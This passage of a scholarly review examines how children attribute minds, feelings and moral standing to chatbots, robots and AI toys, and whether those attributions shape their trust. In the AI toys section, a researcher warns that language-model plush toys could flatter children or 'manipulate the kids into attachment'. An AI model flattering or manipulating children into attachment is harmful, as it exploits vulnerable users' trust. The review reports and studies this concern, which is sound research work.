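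These figures don't show what children think a chatbot is. Children of the Digital Age point out that a child can enjoy a fictional conversation without becoming attached, and that a child who asks for advice may not think of it as companionship. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, argues that British teenagers overwhelmingly choose ChatGPT when they want an AI companion, and treat it as a confidant, not a romantic partner. A 2026 report by McStay and Bakir for the Emotional AI Lab is titled *Do AI Companions Understand? Most UK Teens Say Yes*. But a teenager who says ChatGPT understands her may mean that it grasps what she types, which is hard to dispute, or that it knows how she feels.

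Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions that accompanied the survey, covers a related worry. According to Children of the Digital Age, it looks beyond single harmful messages to what can happen when a chatbot seems attentive, adapts to earlier conversations and keeps offering reassurance. They add that researchers have not yet established how often this leads to reliance, or with what consequences. Believing that a chatbot cares could matter here, since it gives a child another reason to go back to it.

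### What 35 studies report

Jayathilake and Ma's review is the widest survey of how children anthropomorphise language-model chatbots. They searched three databases for studies published between 2022 and August 2025 in which people under eighteen used a chatbot built on a named model. They read 178 papers in full and kept 35. One researcher coded the relevant passages and the other checked the work. They included studies with weak methods because they wanted to describe the field rather than estimate an effect size.

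They identify four "drivers", meaning features of a chatbot that lead children to anthropomorphise it, and connect three of them to the three-factor theory.

| Driver | Studies | What the chatbot does | Link to the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike persona | 19 | Has a backstory, a gendered or accented voice, says "I" | Knowledge of humans |
| Supportive companionship | 16 | Calls itself a friend, jokes, responds to feelings | Wish for company |
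| Adaptive scaffolding | 14 | Adjusts its questions, explanations and encouragement to the child | Wish to understand and predict |
| Non-human embodiment | 10 | Appears as an emu, a penguin or a tree, with matching speech and movement | An addition to the theory |

The third link is doubtful. In the three-factor theory, people anthropomorphise partly because they want to make sense of something unpredictable. Jayathilake and Ma argue that scaffolding encourages anthropomorphism by reducing the child's uncertainty. But if a chatbot is easier to predict, the child should have less need to explain it in human terms. Children may instead see the chatbot as a patient tutor because it behaves like one, which is the first driver again.

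"Driver" is also too strong a word for the evidence. The 35 studies mostly describe what children did with one chatbot, and only three used purely quantitative methods. When children call a chatbot with a name, a voice and a backstory their friend, nobody can tell which of these features mattered, or whether the children would have said the same of a chatbot with none of them. Jayathilake and Ma excluded another 22 papers whose chatbots did not use a language model, such as those that ran on scripts or had a hidden operator. That is reasonable in a review of language models, but it means the review can't compare language-model chatbots with older machines.

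They nevertheless conclude that a language model's conversation may be enough to make children anthropomorphise it, whatever it looks like. Their evidence is the ten studies in which children anthropomorphised emus, lagoons and cartoon animals. If they are right, giving a chatbot a metallic voice or a plain interface will do less to prevent this than designers hope. But these studies are a weak test, because children's books are full of talking animals and many of the characters in the studies had faces or movements that matched their speech. A better test would be a chatbot with no character, only text on a screen.

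The review also covers a narrow range of models and situations. Twenty-eight studies used OpenAI's GPT models, and most studies lasted one session or a few. Its search ended in August 2025, so it leaves out the models behind the chatbots British children were using a year later. Twenty-one studies included twelve-year-olds, more than any other age, and few included children under six. The steepest changes in what children attribute to robots seem to happen at younger ages, so the review can add little to the evidence on age.

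### Dual consciousness

Jayathilake and Ma use the term "dual consciousness" for knowing that a chatbot is a programmed computer system while treating it as a social being with feelings. Their example is a child who says "it's programmed by humans" and still asks the chatbot what its favourite colour is or whether it is happy. They found dual consciousness in 8 of the 35 studies.

Jayathilake and Ma say that children's technical knowledge of chatbots exists alongside their social treatment of them without replacing it. They call this a suspension of disbelief, which is close to Clark and Fischer's account of robots as characters. On the view that children treat machines socially because they lack knowledge, this combination should be unstable, since learning that people programmed the machine should lead children to attribute its mind to the programmers.

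Of the eight studies, three found that children contrasted chatbots with other technology, such as Google or a calculator. In two, children recognised or predicted the chatbot's stock disclaimers about being an AI, and in another two they distinguished its abilities from human creativity. These findings show that children know they are dealing with a machine. Only two studies are listed as finding that children described the chatbot as something that people programmed but that can think for itself. That description is closer to the "free, programmed robots" that Flanagan and Kushnir imagined, and to a new category, than to a suspension of disbelief.

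The child in the example may also be a composite. The studies that Jayathilake and Ma cite for children asking about a chatbot's happiness are not among the eight. They do list four of the eight as studies in which children formed strong emotional ties, for instance by treating the chatbot as a friend, so some groups showed both social treatment and technical knowledge. But as with the Robovie percentages, one child in a group may explain programming while another calls the chatbot a friend. To show whether the same child does both, researchers would have to report results for each child.

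A child who asks a chatbot whether it is happy doesn't necessarily think it can be. She may want to find out, or to see what it will say. Older machines such as the Roomba couldn't answer the question, so it was mostly interviewers who raised it with children. A chatbot can reply, and its reply becomes part of what the child knows about it. If it says it is happy to be talking to her, she may reasonably wonder whether to believe it.

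Jayathilake and Ma's review does not make clear at what age dual consciousness begins. They write that it is largely absent in children under about seven, who are the most inclined to animism and so need it most. Yet their summary lists two of its four forms, including "human-made yet autonomous", for that age group. They also counted any study that spanned several of Piaget's stages under each of those stages, so a study of five- to ten-year-olds could count as evidence about five-year-olds even if only the older children had expressed such ideas.

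### Telling stories with Fluffo

Kim and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 23 children aged five and six, an age group mostly missing from the review, as they made up stories. Only 2 had used a chatbot before, though 21 had used smart speakers. The study's chatbot ran on GPT-4 and appeared on screen as Fluffo, a red panda with moving facial expressions. The researchers introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains. It greeted each child by name, asked questions and worked the child's ideas into the story. A researcher checked every reply before the computer spoke it.

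Each child told a story with Fluffo, with a parent, and with both, for up to ten minutes each. Afterwards the children answered a yes/no questionnaire twice, once about Fluffo and once about the parent. Manzi's team had used the same questionnaire with pictures of robots.

| Average score out of 5 | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving, such as seeing and hearing | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Emotion, such as happiness and sadness | 3.57 | 4.86 |
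| Imagining, such as pretending and joking | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.44 | 4.85 |

The researchers dropped the questions about wanting and intending because answers were missing for more than half the children. On the four remaining groups of questions, Fluffo averaged about 3.9. The Italian children had given the robots an average of 2.7 on the same questionnaire. This is about the closest comparison available between a language-model chatbot and an older kind of machine, and at first sight it suggests that fluency considerably raises children's attributions of mental states.

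But the two studies differ in too many other ways. The Italian average includes seven- and nine-year-olds, who attributed less to the robot than the five-year-olds did. The Italian children judged a robot in a photograph, while the American children had just spent up to twenty minutes making up stories with Fluffo, and liked it. Asked which session was their favourite, 8 of 19 chose the one with Fluffo alone and 4 the one with just their parent. Fluffo was also a cartoon animal with a home in the mountains, so a five-year-old who says that Fluffo can be sad may mean it as they would of a fictional character such as Paddington.

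Some of the high scores may also be accurate. Fluffo turned speech into text and answered it, so a child who said it could hear was mostly right. The emotion score was still high but the lowest of the four, and it is harder to explain this way.

Kim and colleagues recorded activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area linked to thinking about other minds. When children were alone with Fluffo, those who attributed more perception to it had more activity in the right half of this area. The correlation was .68, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When a parent joined in, the correlation was −.66, meaning that children who attributed more perception to Fluffo had less activity. There was no relationship when children were with only the parent. Kim and colleagues suggest that a child who thinks Fluffo can see and hear works harder to guess what it intends, and that a parent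 who explains its odd replies reduces the need for this effort.

The reversal is less informative than it looks. Because each activity measurement is relative to the child's own average, a child who is two units above average with Fluffo and average with the parent must be two units below average in the joint session. The scores were related to activity in the Fluffo session but not in the parent session, so a roughly opposite relationship in the joint session was bound to follow. The arithmetic is not exact because some children had missing sessions. The joint session also always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity could partly explain the lower activity.

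That leaves one correlation, from 18 children. With so few, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about .31 to .87, so the true relationship could be modest or very strong. The children's perception scores ranged only from 2 to 5, and two or three unusual children could shift the result a good deal. The researchers had four brain areas and four questionnaire scores, and they report a link between one area and one score. The link held after they corrected for testing several areas and sessions, and when they allowed for age and sex, but the correction they describe does not cover the four scores.

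Even if the correlation is real, it does not show which came first, because the children answered the questionnaire after all three sessions. Believing that Fluffo could see may have made them think harder about it, or those who were most absorbed in the story may have come to believe that it could see. A shy child who watched the panda's face anxiously might also score high on both. The study did not include a less humanlike chatbot for comparison, so it cannot show whether Fluffo's fluency contributed.

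### AI toys

Fluffo's replies passed through a researcher, a safeguard that the toys companies sell to families do not have. In two sessions in October 2025, Dangol and colleagues at the University of Washington watched eight children aged six to eleven play with Grok, Grem and Gabbo, three plush toys from Curio that run on language models.

At first the children treated the toys much as they would a new classmate. They asked for their names, birthdays and favourite colours. One girl, Ivy, hugged her group's toy when it said its favourite number was seven. She was later disappointed that Gabbo had no phone number, which she thought it needed "so it can talk to us whenever they want". A boy named Elias tickled a toy's toes and was let down when it did not laugh.

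The children recorded what the toys told them as facts. When Grem said that it could not draw, Logan wrote that on a sticky note. When he announced that the group knew three things about their toy, Ivy said they knew four, because it didn't know Taylor Swift. An older toy with a fixed set of lines would soon have run out of such facts, but a toy with a language model can supply a birthday, friends and a preference for cosy beaches whenever a child asks. Children therefore do not need to invent a character for it.

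The toys then talked over the children, lost track of stories and would stop only at the exact phrase "go to sleep". Elias said that his toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Nina, who had lifted Grem up to introduce herself, ended by saying, "Yeah, this thing does not work." Two boys compared their toy unfavourably with Alexa, an older device, which they said interrupts less and responds faster. So a language model does not guarantee a better conversation.

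Some children began trying to defeat the toys. Joon asked one for "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5" and cheered when it was confused. Logan was unsettled when a toy got its arithmetic right, because "it's weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12". UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) reports that children called the toys "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them into the ocean. Aayushi Dangol, who led the research with Meghna Gupta, warned that such toys could flatter children too much or "manipulate the kids into attachment".

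Nina's change from "My name is Nina" to "this thing" may not mean that failures forced her to revise her idea of the machine, as the neo-Piagetian proposal describes, because people also say "this thing" of a car they have named. The eight children were probably quicker to find fault than most, since they belonged to a group that regularly helps researchers design technology and had been asked for likes, dislikes and ideas. The researchers did not ask a standard set of questions about whether the toys think or feel. The same children moved easily between courtesy and mockery within an hour or so, which makes a single polite question weak evidence of what a child believes.

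### Whether fluency raises attributions

A fluent chatbot could lead a child to think it has more of a mind than a smart speaker with scripted replies. Or it could leave her opinion unchanged but give her many more chances to show it, because it asks about her day, answers questions about itself and can keep the conversation going. Researchers would record more social behaviour in either case.

Young children attributed feelings to older machines too. Most preschoolers in Xu and Warschauer's interviews said a smart speaker had emotional abilities, and most children in the AIBO study said the robot dog could have feelings, even though it could not hold a conversation. Fluffo's score of 3.57 out of 5 for emotion is therefore not clearly due to its language model.

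The case for a real increase is stronger for agency than for feelings. Fluffo's highest score was for knowing, and children can reasonably think that a machine that follows their story understands something. Older children might be affected the most, since they had kept calling machines smart even as they stopped saying that machines feel. For feelings, the evidence so far fits the second explanation at least as well. Children may ask chatbots whether they are happy because chatbots are the first machines to give an interesting answer.

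Easier expression could turn into belief through repeated conversation. A child who asks the same chatbot every evening how it is, and always hears that it has missed her, may treat those answers as evidence that it has feelings. Most research, like the panda study, relies on single sessions, which cannot show whether such repetition changes her mind.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would randomly assign children to a scripted version of a character or one that runs on a language model, with the same voice and face. Further versions could remove its memory, its use of "I" or its expressions of sympathy, one at a time. Before and after several weeks of use, the children would answer identical questions about the character, a person and a toaster. If fluency raises attributions, children with the language model should give the character higher scores than the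 others do, even when the interviewer calls it "the computer program" instead of Fluffo. If fluency only makes attributions easier to express, these children should talk to the character more and in friendlier terms, but give it about the same scores as the others do.

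## Whether children who attribute feelings also grant moral standing

A child's belief that a robot or chatbot has feelings does not settle how the child thinks people should treat it. Most adults think it matters when something suffers. If children reason the same way, a lesson that persuades them that machines feel nothing should also persuade them that nobody can wrong a machine. But children may object to hitting a robot for reasons unrelated to its feelings, and the lesson would not change those objections.

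### Three moral judgements

A child who says "it's wrong to hit the robot" may mean only that hitting is rude or causes damage. The child may instead mean that the robot would suffer, or that it has rights that apply even when nobody is hurting it, such as a right not to be sold.

Shen (2015), in *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, asked about feelings and moral standing separately. The study had 120 children, half aged eight or nine and half fourteen or fifteen. Each spent time with Momo, which was either a humanoid robot that families could buy or a similar character on a screen. Then an adult working with the researchers hit Momo with a book, and an interviewer asked the child whether this was all right and why. Shen counted children as objecting for Momo's own sake if they thought the hitting was wrong even where hitting robots is the custom, and gave a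 reason that concerned Momo, not its owner. Kahn and colleagues had used much the same test for Robovie.

The interviewer asked the same questions about a person, a pet and a basic mobile phone, and then asked about rights. These are the answers of the children who met the robot.

| Percentage of children | Robot, age 8–9 | Robot, age 14–15 | Pet, age 8–9 | Pet, age 14–15 | Phone, age 8–9 | Phone, age 14–15 |
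|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not all right to hit it | 100 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 47 |
| Wrong for its own sake | 93 | 43 | 100 | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| Has a right not to be experimented on | 69 | 3 | 93 | 70 | 7 | 0 |
| Has a right not to be owned and sold | 7 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Asking only whether it was all right to hit Momo would have shown almost no difference between the age groups. Of the 27 teenagers who objected, 14 either accepted hitting where it was the custom or gave no reason that concerned Momo. Many children also objected to hitting the phone, but only one did so for the phone's sake.

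Few children thought that Momo had a right not to be owned, but few thought so of pets either, so that question is of little use for judging the moral standing they grant to anything except people. The question about experiments is more informative. Over two-thirds of the younger children thought that Momo had a right not to be experimented on, but only one teenager did, although 13 of the 30 teenagers thought that hitting Momo wronged it. Kahn and colleagues had likewise found that children were much more likely to think Robovie deserved fair treatment than to think it had rights.

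The two age groups also gave different reasons. Most of the younger children who objected for Momo's sake said that the blow had hurt its feelings. Seven of the 13 teenagers who objected for its sake mentioned what Shen calls artificial emotion, meaning feelings that a machine has or displays because someone programmed it to. One fourteen-year-old argued that even if code makes robots feel sad, "then they are still sad". This teenager already knew about the programming, so a lesson on how robots work might not have changed the answer. Shen also scored each child's experience with smartphones, robots and computers, but none of the scores predicted whether children objected for Momo's sake once age was taken into account.

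### Four experiments with a boy, a robot and a bear

Reinecke and colleagues tested whether attributed feelings and moral standing decline together as children get older. They ran three experiments with a total of 415 children and one with 156 American adults.

In the first experiment, 116 children aged four to thirteen each heard a story in which a boy named Matt pushed over and insulted Drew, who was a boy, a robot or a toy bear. The children said how much this hurt Drew and how much trouble Matt should get into, and they rated Drew's agency and experience. In the second experiment, adults answered the same questions online.

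| Average rating (0 to 3) | Boy | Robot | Bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children: agency | 2.26 | 2.19 | 0.90 |
| Children: experience | 2.50 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Children: how much it hurt Drew | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Adults: agency | 2.49 | 1.79 | 0.35 |
| Adults: experience | 2.63 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Adults: how much it hurt Drew | 2.27 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

The children thought the robot could feel less than the boy, but the difference in how much they thought each was hurt was not quite significant. They wanted Matt punished about equally for mistreating the robot or the boy, and less for mistreating the bear. The adults thought the robot could feel no more than the bear.

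The first experiment had too few children at some ages to test for an age trend, so the third included 148 children spread more evenly between five and ten. Each child judged all three versions of Drew. This time the researchers asked whether Matt's behaviour was okay instead of whether Drew was hurt, because a child may think that something can suffer and still not care. On a scale from 0 to 3, children on average rated mistreating the robot 0.31 points more acceptable than mistreating the boy, and mistreating the bear 1.14 points more acceptable.

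Older children saw a larger difference between the boy and the robot. For each unit of age in the researchers' model, the gap in attributed experience grew by 0.34 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). The gap in how acceptable it was to mistreat them grew by 0.10 (0.03 to 0.18), and the gap in how much punishment Matt deserved grew by 0.13. So, relative to the boy, children's attributions of feeling to the robot fell with age about three times as fast as their moral concern for it.

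In the fourth experiment, 151 children aged five to ten did the donation task. They gave more to the robot than to the rock, but not reliably less than to the boy or more than to the bear. The gap between the experience they attributed to the boy and to the robot again grew with age, by 0.32 of a point. The gap in donations grew by 0.12 of a token, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero.

### Whether attributed feeling accounts for the age trend

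In the third experiment, children who rated a character one point higher for experience rated mistreating it as 0.24 points less acceptable, compared with 0.13 points for agency. In the donation task, after controlling for the recipient, an extra point of experience went with 0.12 more tokens and an extra point of agency with 0.11. A child who thought the robot could feel "a lot" would therefore give it only about a third of a token more than a child who thought it could feel nothing.

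Researchers usually use a mediation analysis to test whether the decline in attributed feeling accounts for the decline in moral concern. It estimates how much of the age trend disappears after controlling for attributed feeling. Reinecke and colleagues did not report one, but their figures allow a rough calculation. If the gap in experience grows by 0.34 and each point of experience corresponds to 0.24 points of moral concern, the gap in moral concern should grow by about 0.08. The same calculation for agency adds 0.03, for a total of 0.11, which is about as large as the whole age trend in moral judgements.

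For donations, the calculation gives about 0.05 of a token, less than half the age trend. Changes in what children attribute to robots could therefore explain the age trend in what they say is okay, but perhaps not all of the trend in what they give. The estimates are too imprecise to settle either point. Even a proper mediation analysis would not show that believing the robot has feelings causes a child to care about it.

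Agency seems to matter to children but not to adults. In *Developmental changes in perceived moral standing of robots*, an earlier report on three of the experiments, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2021) found that children who credited Drew with more agency also thought that Matt had hurt him more, while for adults only experience made a difference. A child who learns that a robot cannot be hungry or afraid may still think it can be hurt, because it remembers things and makes plans.

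### Living things, robots and objects

Sommer and colleagues (2019) placed a box over various living things, robots and objects as a mild form of harm, and measured how children aged four to ten reacted. Ayalon, Hok and colleagues (2023) report in *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* that the children thought robots deserved some moral consideration, less than living things but more than objects. Older children were more willing than younger ones to accept harm to objects and animal-like robots, but age made no difference for living things or humanoid robots.

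This seems to conflict with the age trend that Reinecke and colleagues found for a humanoid robot. But that trend was small, and Sommer and colleagues' study, which stopped at age ten, could easily have missed it. In Shen's study, the share of children who objected, for the robot's own sake, to hitting it fell by half between ages 8–9 and 14–15. Much of the decline in moral concern may therefore happen after age ten.

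Sommer and colleagues also found that children thought harming a dog was as wrong as harming a child, but that giving away a child was worse than giving away a dog. So children distinguish between harming and owning with animals too, and their willingness to let people own robots does not show that they think robots feel nothing.

Ayalon and colleagues told 273 children aged four to nine a story in which someone gave a leftover treat to one child rather than throw it away. A second recipient, either a child or a robot, lost nothing but ended up with less. Children thought this was fairer when the second recipient was a robot. In a second experiment, which added a video of the robot's mechanical movements, they also expected the robot to be less upset than a child would be, and older children distinguished more sharply between the two. We would expect these results if children judged fairness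 by whether they thought the robot would mind. But they may instead have believed that the robot had no claim to the treat, and inferred from this that it would not mind.

In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives* (2026), Zeng, Wu and colleagues asked 38 Chinese children aged about six whether to divert a vehicle from one group of characters to another. The characters in each scene were either all humans or all robots, and the children had already learned which ones had helped others and which had hurt them. The children rated saving robots as just as appropriate as saving humans when the characters they could save had helped others, but less appropriate when those characters had hurt others. Zeng and colleagues suggest that children may grant humans some moral consideration however they behave, but grant it to robots only if they behave well. They did not ask what the children thought the characters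 could feel, and no child had to choose between a human and a robot.

Reinecke and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to chatbots, which have no humanlike body. The on-screen character in Shen's study is the closest to a chatbot. Among the younger children, 47 per cent objected to hitting the character out of concern for it, compared with 93 per cent for the robot. Among the teenagers, the figures were 17 and 43 per cent. But a book that hits a screen does not touch the character, so the children may have doubted that it was harmed, whatever they thought about its mind. Insults would be a fairer test, since people can insult a chatbot but not push it over. In the earlier report, Reinecke and colleagues found that it made little difference whether Matt pushed Drew or called him names, so a body may matter less when the harm is verbal.

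### Why attributed feeling and moral concern go together

When asked, Shen's younger participants said they cared about a robot because it could feel, but other results suggest that moral concern depends on more than whether people think a robot can feel. The American children who credited Nao with more experience than Alexa or the Roomba thought it about equally wrong to mistreat all three. Reinecke and colleagues' adults rated the robot 2.29 points below the boy for experience, but wanted Matt punished only 0.37 of a point less for mistreating it than for mistreating the boy. They also wanted him punished more for mistreating the robot than for mistreating the bear, though they thought neither could feel much.

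Treating a robot kindly may also make it seem to have feelings. Tanibe, Hashimoto and Karasawa (2017), in *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, tested this with 129 adults in Japan, most of them of student age. Each read a story about a relative's housework robot that had broken down. In some versions the reader or the relative repaired it, and in others one of them just moved it to the next room.

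Readers who imagined repairing the robot themselves thought it more capable of pleasure than those who imagined moving it. They also agreed more that it had moral rights and were more reluctant to throw it away, but they were no more reluctant to hit it with a bat. Imagining that a relative had repaired it did not have these effects. Ratings of the robot's capacity for pleasure statistically accounted for the differences in belief about its rights and in reluctance to throw it away.

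Tanibe and colleagues explain this with a theory that people expect any good or bad act to be done to someone, so when they are kind to a robot, they suppose that it can enjoy the kindness. Ward and colleagues had earlier found, similarly, that adults attributed more capacity for pain to a robot when someone mistreated it. The effect of kindness was much weaker when Tanibe and colleagues looked at experience as a whole instead of pleasure alone. Their participants were acquaintances of the researchers and their assistants, and only imagined helping the robot.

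If children react as these adults did, some of the feelings they attribute to machines may come from the stories researchers tell them. The children in Reinecke and colleagues' study heard about Matt pushing a robot and rated its mind in the same session, and those in Shen's study watched someone hit Momo before explaining what Momo felt. The effect cannot always be strong, though, because the adults who heard about Matt still credited the robot with almost no capacity for experience.

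Children help robots without much encouragement. *Young Children's Indiscriminate Helping Behavior Toward a Humanoid Robot* found that three-year-olds helped a robot whether or not it was friendly or seemed to act on its own. Such children would have many chances to conclude that a robot appreciates their help, but none of these studies tested whether helping a robot leads children to credit it with a mind.

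A third possibility is that children apply to robots a general rule against breaking things and being rude, whether or not the robot can feel. Shen found good evidence of such a rule. Of the 60 children who did not object on Momo's behalf to hitting it, 36 still rated the hitting at least 5 on a seriousness scale from 1 to 9. All 36 had given reasons that concerned people, mostly their belongings or money and otherwise their feelings.

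It is plausible that rules against damage and rudeness account for much of what teenagers say, but that younger children also think of the robot's feelings. A rule against damage does not explain why children thought it nearly as bad to insult a robot as to push it, since an insult breaks nothing. A rule against rudeness would explain that, but not why they were much more tolerant of rudeness to a bear. Neither rule explains why so many eight- and nine-year-olds said that Momo was sad.

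### If a lesson persuades a child that a robot feels nothing

Suppose a seven-year-old says it is wrong to hit a robot, and a lesson then convinces her that robots cannot feel. If she cared about the robot only because of its feelings, she should stop thinking that anyone can wrong it. She should give it fewer tokens when sharing them out and see nothing wrong with insulting it in private. She might still object to hitting it because it belongs to someone.

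If a child was following a general rule, the lesson should not change whether she thinks hitting or insulting the robot is okay. Before the lesson, she would have said the same about a phone, at least about hitting it, and her reasons would already have been about the owner or good manners.

If a child's kindness to a robot makes it seem to have feelings, a lesson that it has none may work only for a while. She may accept the lesson that day but keep tucking the robot into bed, and come to think again that it likes this. In that case, the lesson would last longer if it also changed how she plays with the robot. A teacher who explains that a robot cannot feel might undo the explanation by giving the class the robot to look after.

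Researchers can tell these possibilities apart only if they ask children for their reasons, include a plain object such as a phone, and repeat the questions weeks later. They also need to check that the lesson persuaded the child that the robot feels nothing, and not just that it is a machine, because Shen's fourteen-year-old already knew it was a machine and still thought it was sad.

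## Whether these attributions guide trust and disclosure

Adults who want to correct children's ideas about machine minds usually worry that a child who thinks a chatbot understands the world may believe its mistakes, and that a child who thinks it cares may tell it things a parent ought to hear. Both worries assume that children's attributions affect how they use machines. The donation task gave some reason to doubt this, since children who thought a robot could feel a lot gave it hardly more than children who thought it could feel nothing.

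Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze (2024), in *Honest machines*, distinguish epistemic trust, which depends largely on how reliable an informant has been, from social trust, which is confidence that someone means well. A child can have one without the other, for example by telling a secret to a friend who is bad at sums. So a lesson might reduce a child's trust in what a chatbot says without making the child less willing to confide in it.

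### Robots with a mind, a heart or a body

Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi tested most directly whether attributions change trust, by telling children what kind of mind each robot had. Their three studies included 287 children aged six to nine in the United States.

The children saw pictures of four NAO robots that differed only in colour. The experimenter said one could understand things with its mind, meaning it could remember, make choices, talk and work out how to do things. Another could feel things in its heart, such as happiness, sadness and love, and knew what was nice and what was mean. A third could feel hunger, pain, tiredness and sickness in its body. The fourth could do none of the things the child could do.

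In the first study, 95 children rated the robots. The descriptions did not specify what each robot lacked, so a child could assume that the robot with a heart was clever too. In the second study, with 96 other children, the experimenter therefore said what each robot could not do, then checked that the child had understood.

| Average rating in the second study (0 to 3) | Mind | Heart | Body | None of these |
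|---|---|---|---|---|
| How smart it is | 2.28 | 1.51 | 1.34 | 0.79 |
| How much the child would like to learn from it | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.51 | 0.99 |
| How nice it is | 1.94 | 2.45 | 2.02 | 1.56 |
| How much the child would want to be its friend | 2.03 | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.27 |
| How similar it is to children | 1.32 | 1.46 | 1.40 | 0.52 |

Children thought the robot with a mind was the smartest and the robot with a heart was the nicest. They wanted to be friends with the two about equally, even though they had just heard that the robot with a mind could not feel happy, sad or loving. So a child may want a machine as a friend without thinking it has feelings.

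Children began to distinguish between kinds of mind at around seven or eight. The differences grew mainly because older children gave lower ratings to the robots without the relevant ability. For example, older children rated the robots with a heart or a body as less smart than younger children did, but rated the robot with a mind as about equally smart.

The third study tested whether these opinions affected children's choices. Two robots at a time gave 48 children different made-up names for an unfamiliar object, and each child decided which name was right. Another 48 children heard that the robots had given different amounts of stickers, toys or cookies to a box for children who had none. Without knowing how much each had given, the children chose which robot's amount to copy.

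From about seven and a half, children believed the robot with a mind over the robot with a heart in more than 63 per cent of choices about names. When they decided whose sharing to copy, they picked these two robots equally often at every age. From eight and a half, they preferred the robot with a mind to the robot with a body in both tasks. They had no preference between the robots with a heart and a body in either task.

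This is good evidence that what children believe about a robot's mind can change whether they believe what it says. But only the ability to think made a difference. The robot that could love was no more persuasive than the one that could feel hungry. Even that effect may have little to do with minds, because a robot that can remember things and work things out is a more competent source, and children might prefer a good search engine to a bad one for the same reason.

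The results tell us less about what a lesson would do. The third study left out the robot with no mental abilities, so it cannot show how much less children would believe such a robot. That robot got low ratings, but the experimenter had said it could not do anything a child can do, including talk or remember, and a teacher could not honestly say that about ChatGPT. A fairer test would compare two chatbots that answer equally well, one with feelings and one without.

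The third study also used the first study's vaguer descriptions without checking that children had understood them, so Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi advise caution about the sharing results. Copying how many cookies a robot gave away is also very different from telling it a secret.

### Judging informants before age seven

Outside an experiment, nobody tells a child which abilities a robot has, so the child must judge by what it does. Psychologists study this with selective-trust tasks. Typically, two informants name familiar objects, and one gets the names wrong. The informants then disagree about the name of a new object, and the child decides whom to ask or believe.

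*Children's social and cognitive interactions with robots*, a symposium programme from the Society for Research in Child Development, summarises a study in which children aged three to six chose between a human and a robot informant. The three-year-olds trusted the human too much, regardless of which informant was more reliable. The older children preferred the more reliable informant, whether it was the human or the robot.

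Hoehl and colleagues describe a similar study by Baumann and others, in which three-year-olds trusted a reliable robot and an unreliable human equally, and five-year-olds preferred the robot. The study tested whether children care more about an informant's similarity to them than about its competence, according to The New Daily's *Little kids trust know-all robots more than incompetent humans* (2023). Competence mattered more to the five-year-olds, who preferred the reliable robot whether or not it looked human, so its resemblance to a person probably doesn't explain their trust.

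Making a child choose between two informants can exaggerate a small preference. The psychologists Li Xiaoqian and Quin Yow therefore showed each child only one, either the robot NAO or a woman who copied its movements. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* reports that children accepted new information from an accurate informant, whether robot or human. Younger children, but not older ones, were more forgiving of an inaccurate human than of an inaccurate robot.

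Children may even prefer a robot to an equally accurate human. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an online study of 111 children aged three to six that found this preference. The children thought that an unreliable human had made mistakes on purpose, but did not think this of an unreliable robot. The researchers, Rebecca Stower and colleagues, concluded that how reliable a child thinks a robot is has little to do with how much agency the child attributes to it.

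In a 2020 study by Brink and Wellman, three-year-olds trusted a robot more when it seemed to have agency. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi call the evidence mixed on whether children's trust in a robot depends on their seeing a mind in it, but children do respond to a robot's accuracy.

Age might explain some of the disagreement. A meta-analysis that Hoehl and colleagues cite found that children aged four to six consistently gave more weight to an informant's reliability than to its social characteristics, while younger children did not. If so, a robot that seems to have a mind may be more believable mainly to these younger children, who are too young for most AI lessons.

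### Why older children turn to devices for facts

Lauren Girouard (also published as Girouard-Hallam) and Susan Gelman summarise their research on older children in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026). They report that by age seven, children often prefer technology to other children, teachers and other adults as a source of facts about science and current events, and even for predictions about the future, which can't be looked up.

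Children's reasons for trusting a source mostly concern what it is good for. Girouard's group at the University of Michigan asked 125 children aged seven to fourteen about trusting a chatbot or a grown-up. According to *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, the children recognised that a chatbot is fast and perhaps accurate but cannot experience things or empathise. They trusted adults because of adults' experiences and perceptions. These children could find a chatbot useful without thinking it has feelings, but they seemed to trust it less on some subjects because it lacks experience.

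An earlier study by Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch found the same division. Seven- and eight-year-olds were more likely than four- and five-year-olds to ask a voice assistant for facts and a person for personal information.

Between about four and eleven, children attribute less and less feeling to machines, but over much of the same period they increasingly turn to machines for facts. This counts against the idea that attributed feelings make children rely on them. Attributed intelligence fits the trend better, because older children still call machines smart.

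Children can prefer to ask a device questions without trusting its answers more than a person's. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) let 30 children aged five and six choose whether to learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo or a person. The children preferred to ask the Echo, but when the Echo and the person then contradicted each other, they showed no preference for either answer. A talking speaker may be more fun to ask, and recording only whom the children asked would have made this preference look like trust.

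Results also depend on which sources researchers compare. In *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), children and adults both trusted a voice assistant more than a human. But in a 2019 study by Wang and colleagues, seven- and eight-year-olds preferred a teacher to the internet, while adults preferred the internet. Girouard and Gelman's "by age 7" therefore describes a common preference, and children may still prefer a teacher they respect.

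Seeing a machine fail does not always make people cautious, either. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults met a robot guide during what seemed to be a real fire, with an alarm and smoke. All of them followed it, although half had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. They may have assumed that somebody had designed the robot for emergencies, which they could do without thinking that it cared about them.

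### A parent or ChatGPT

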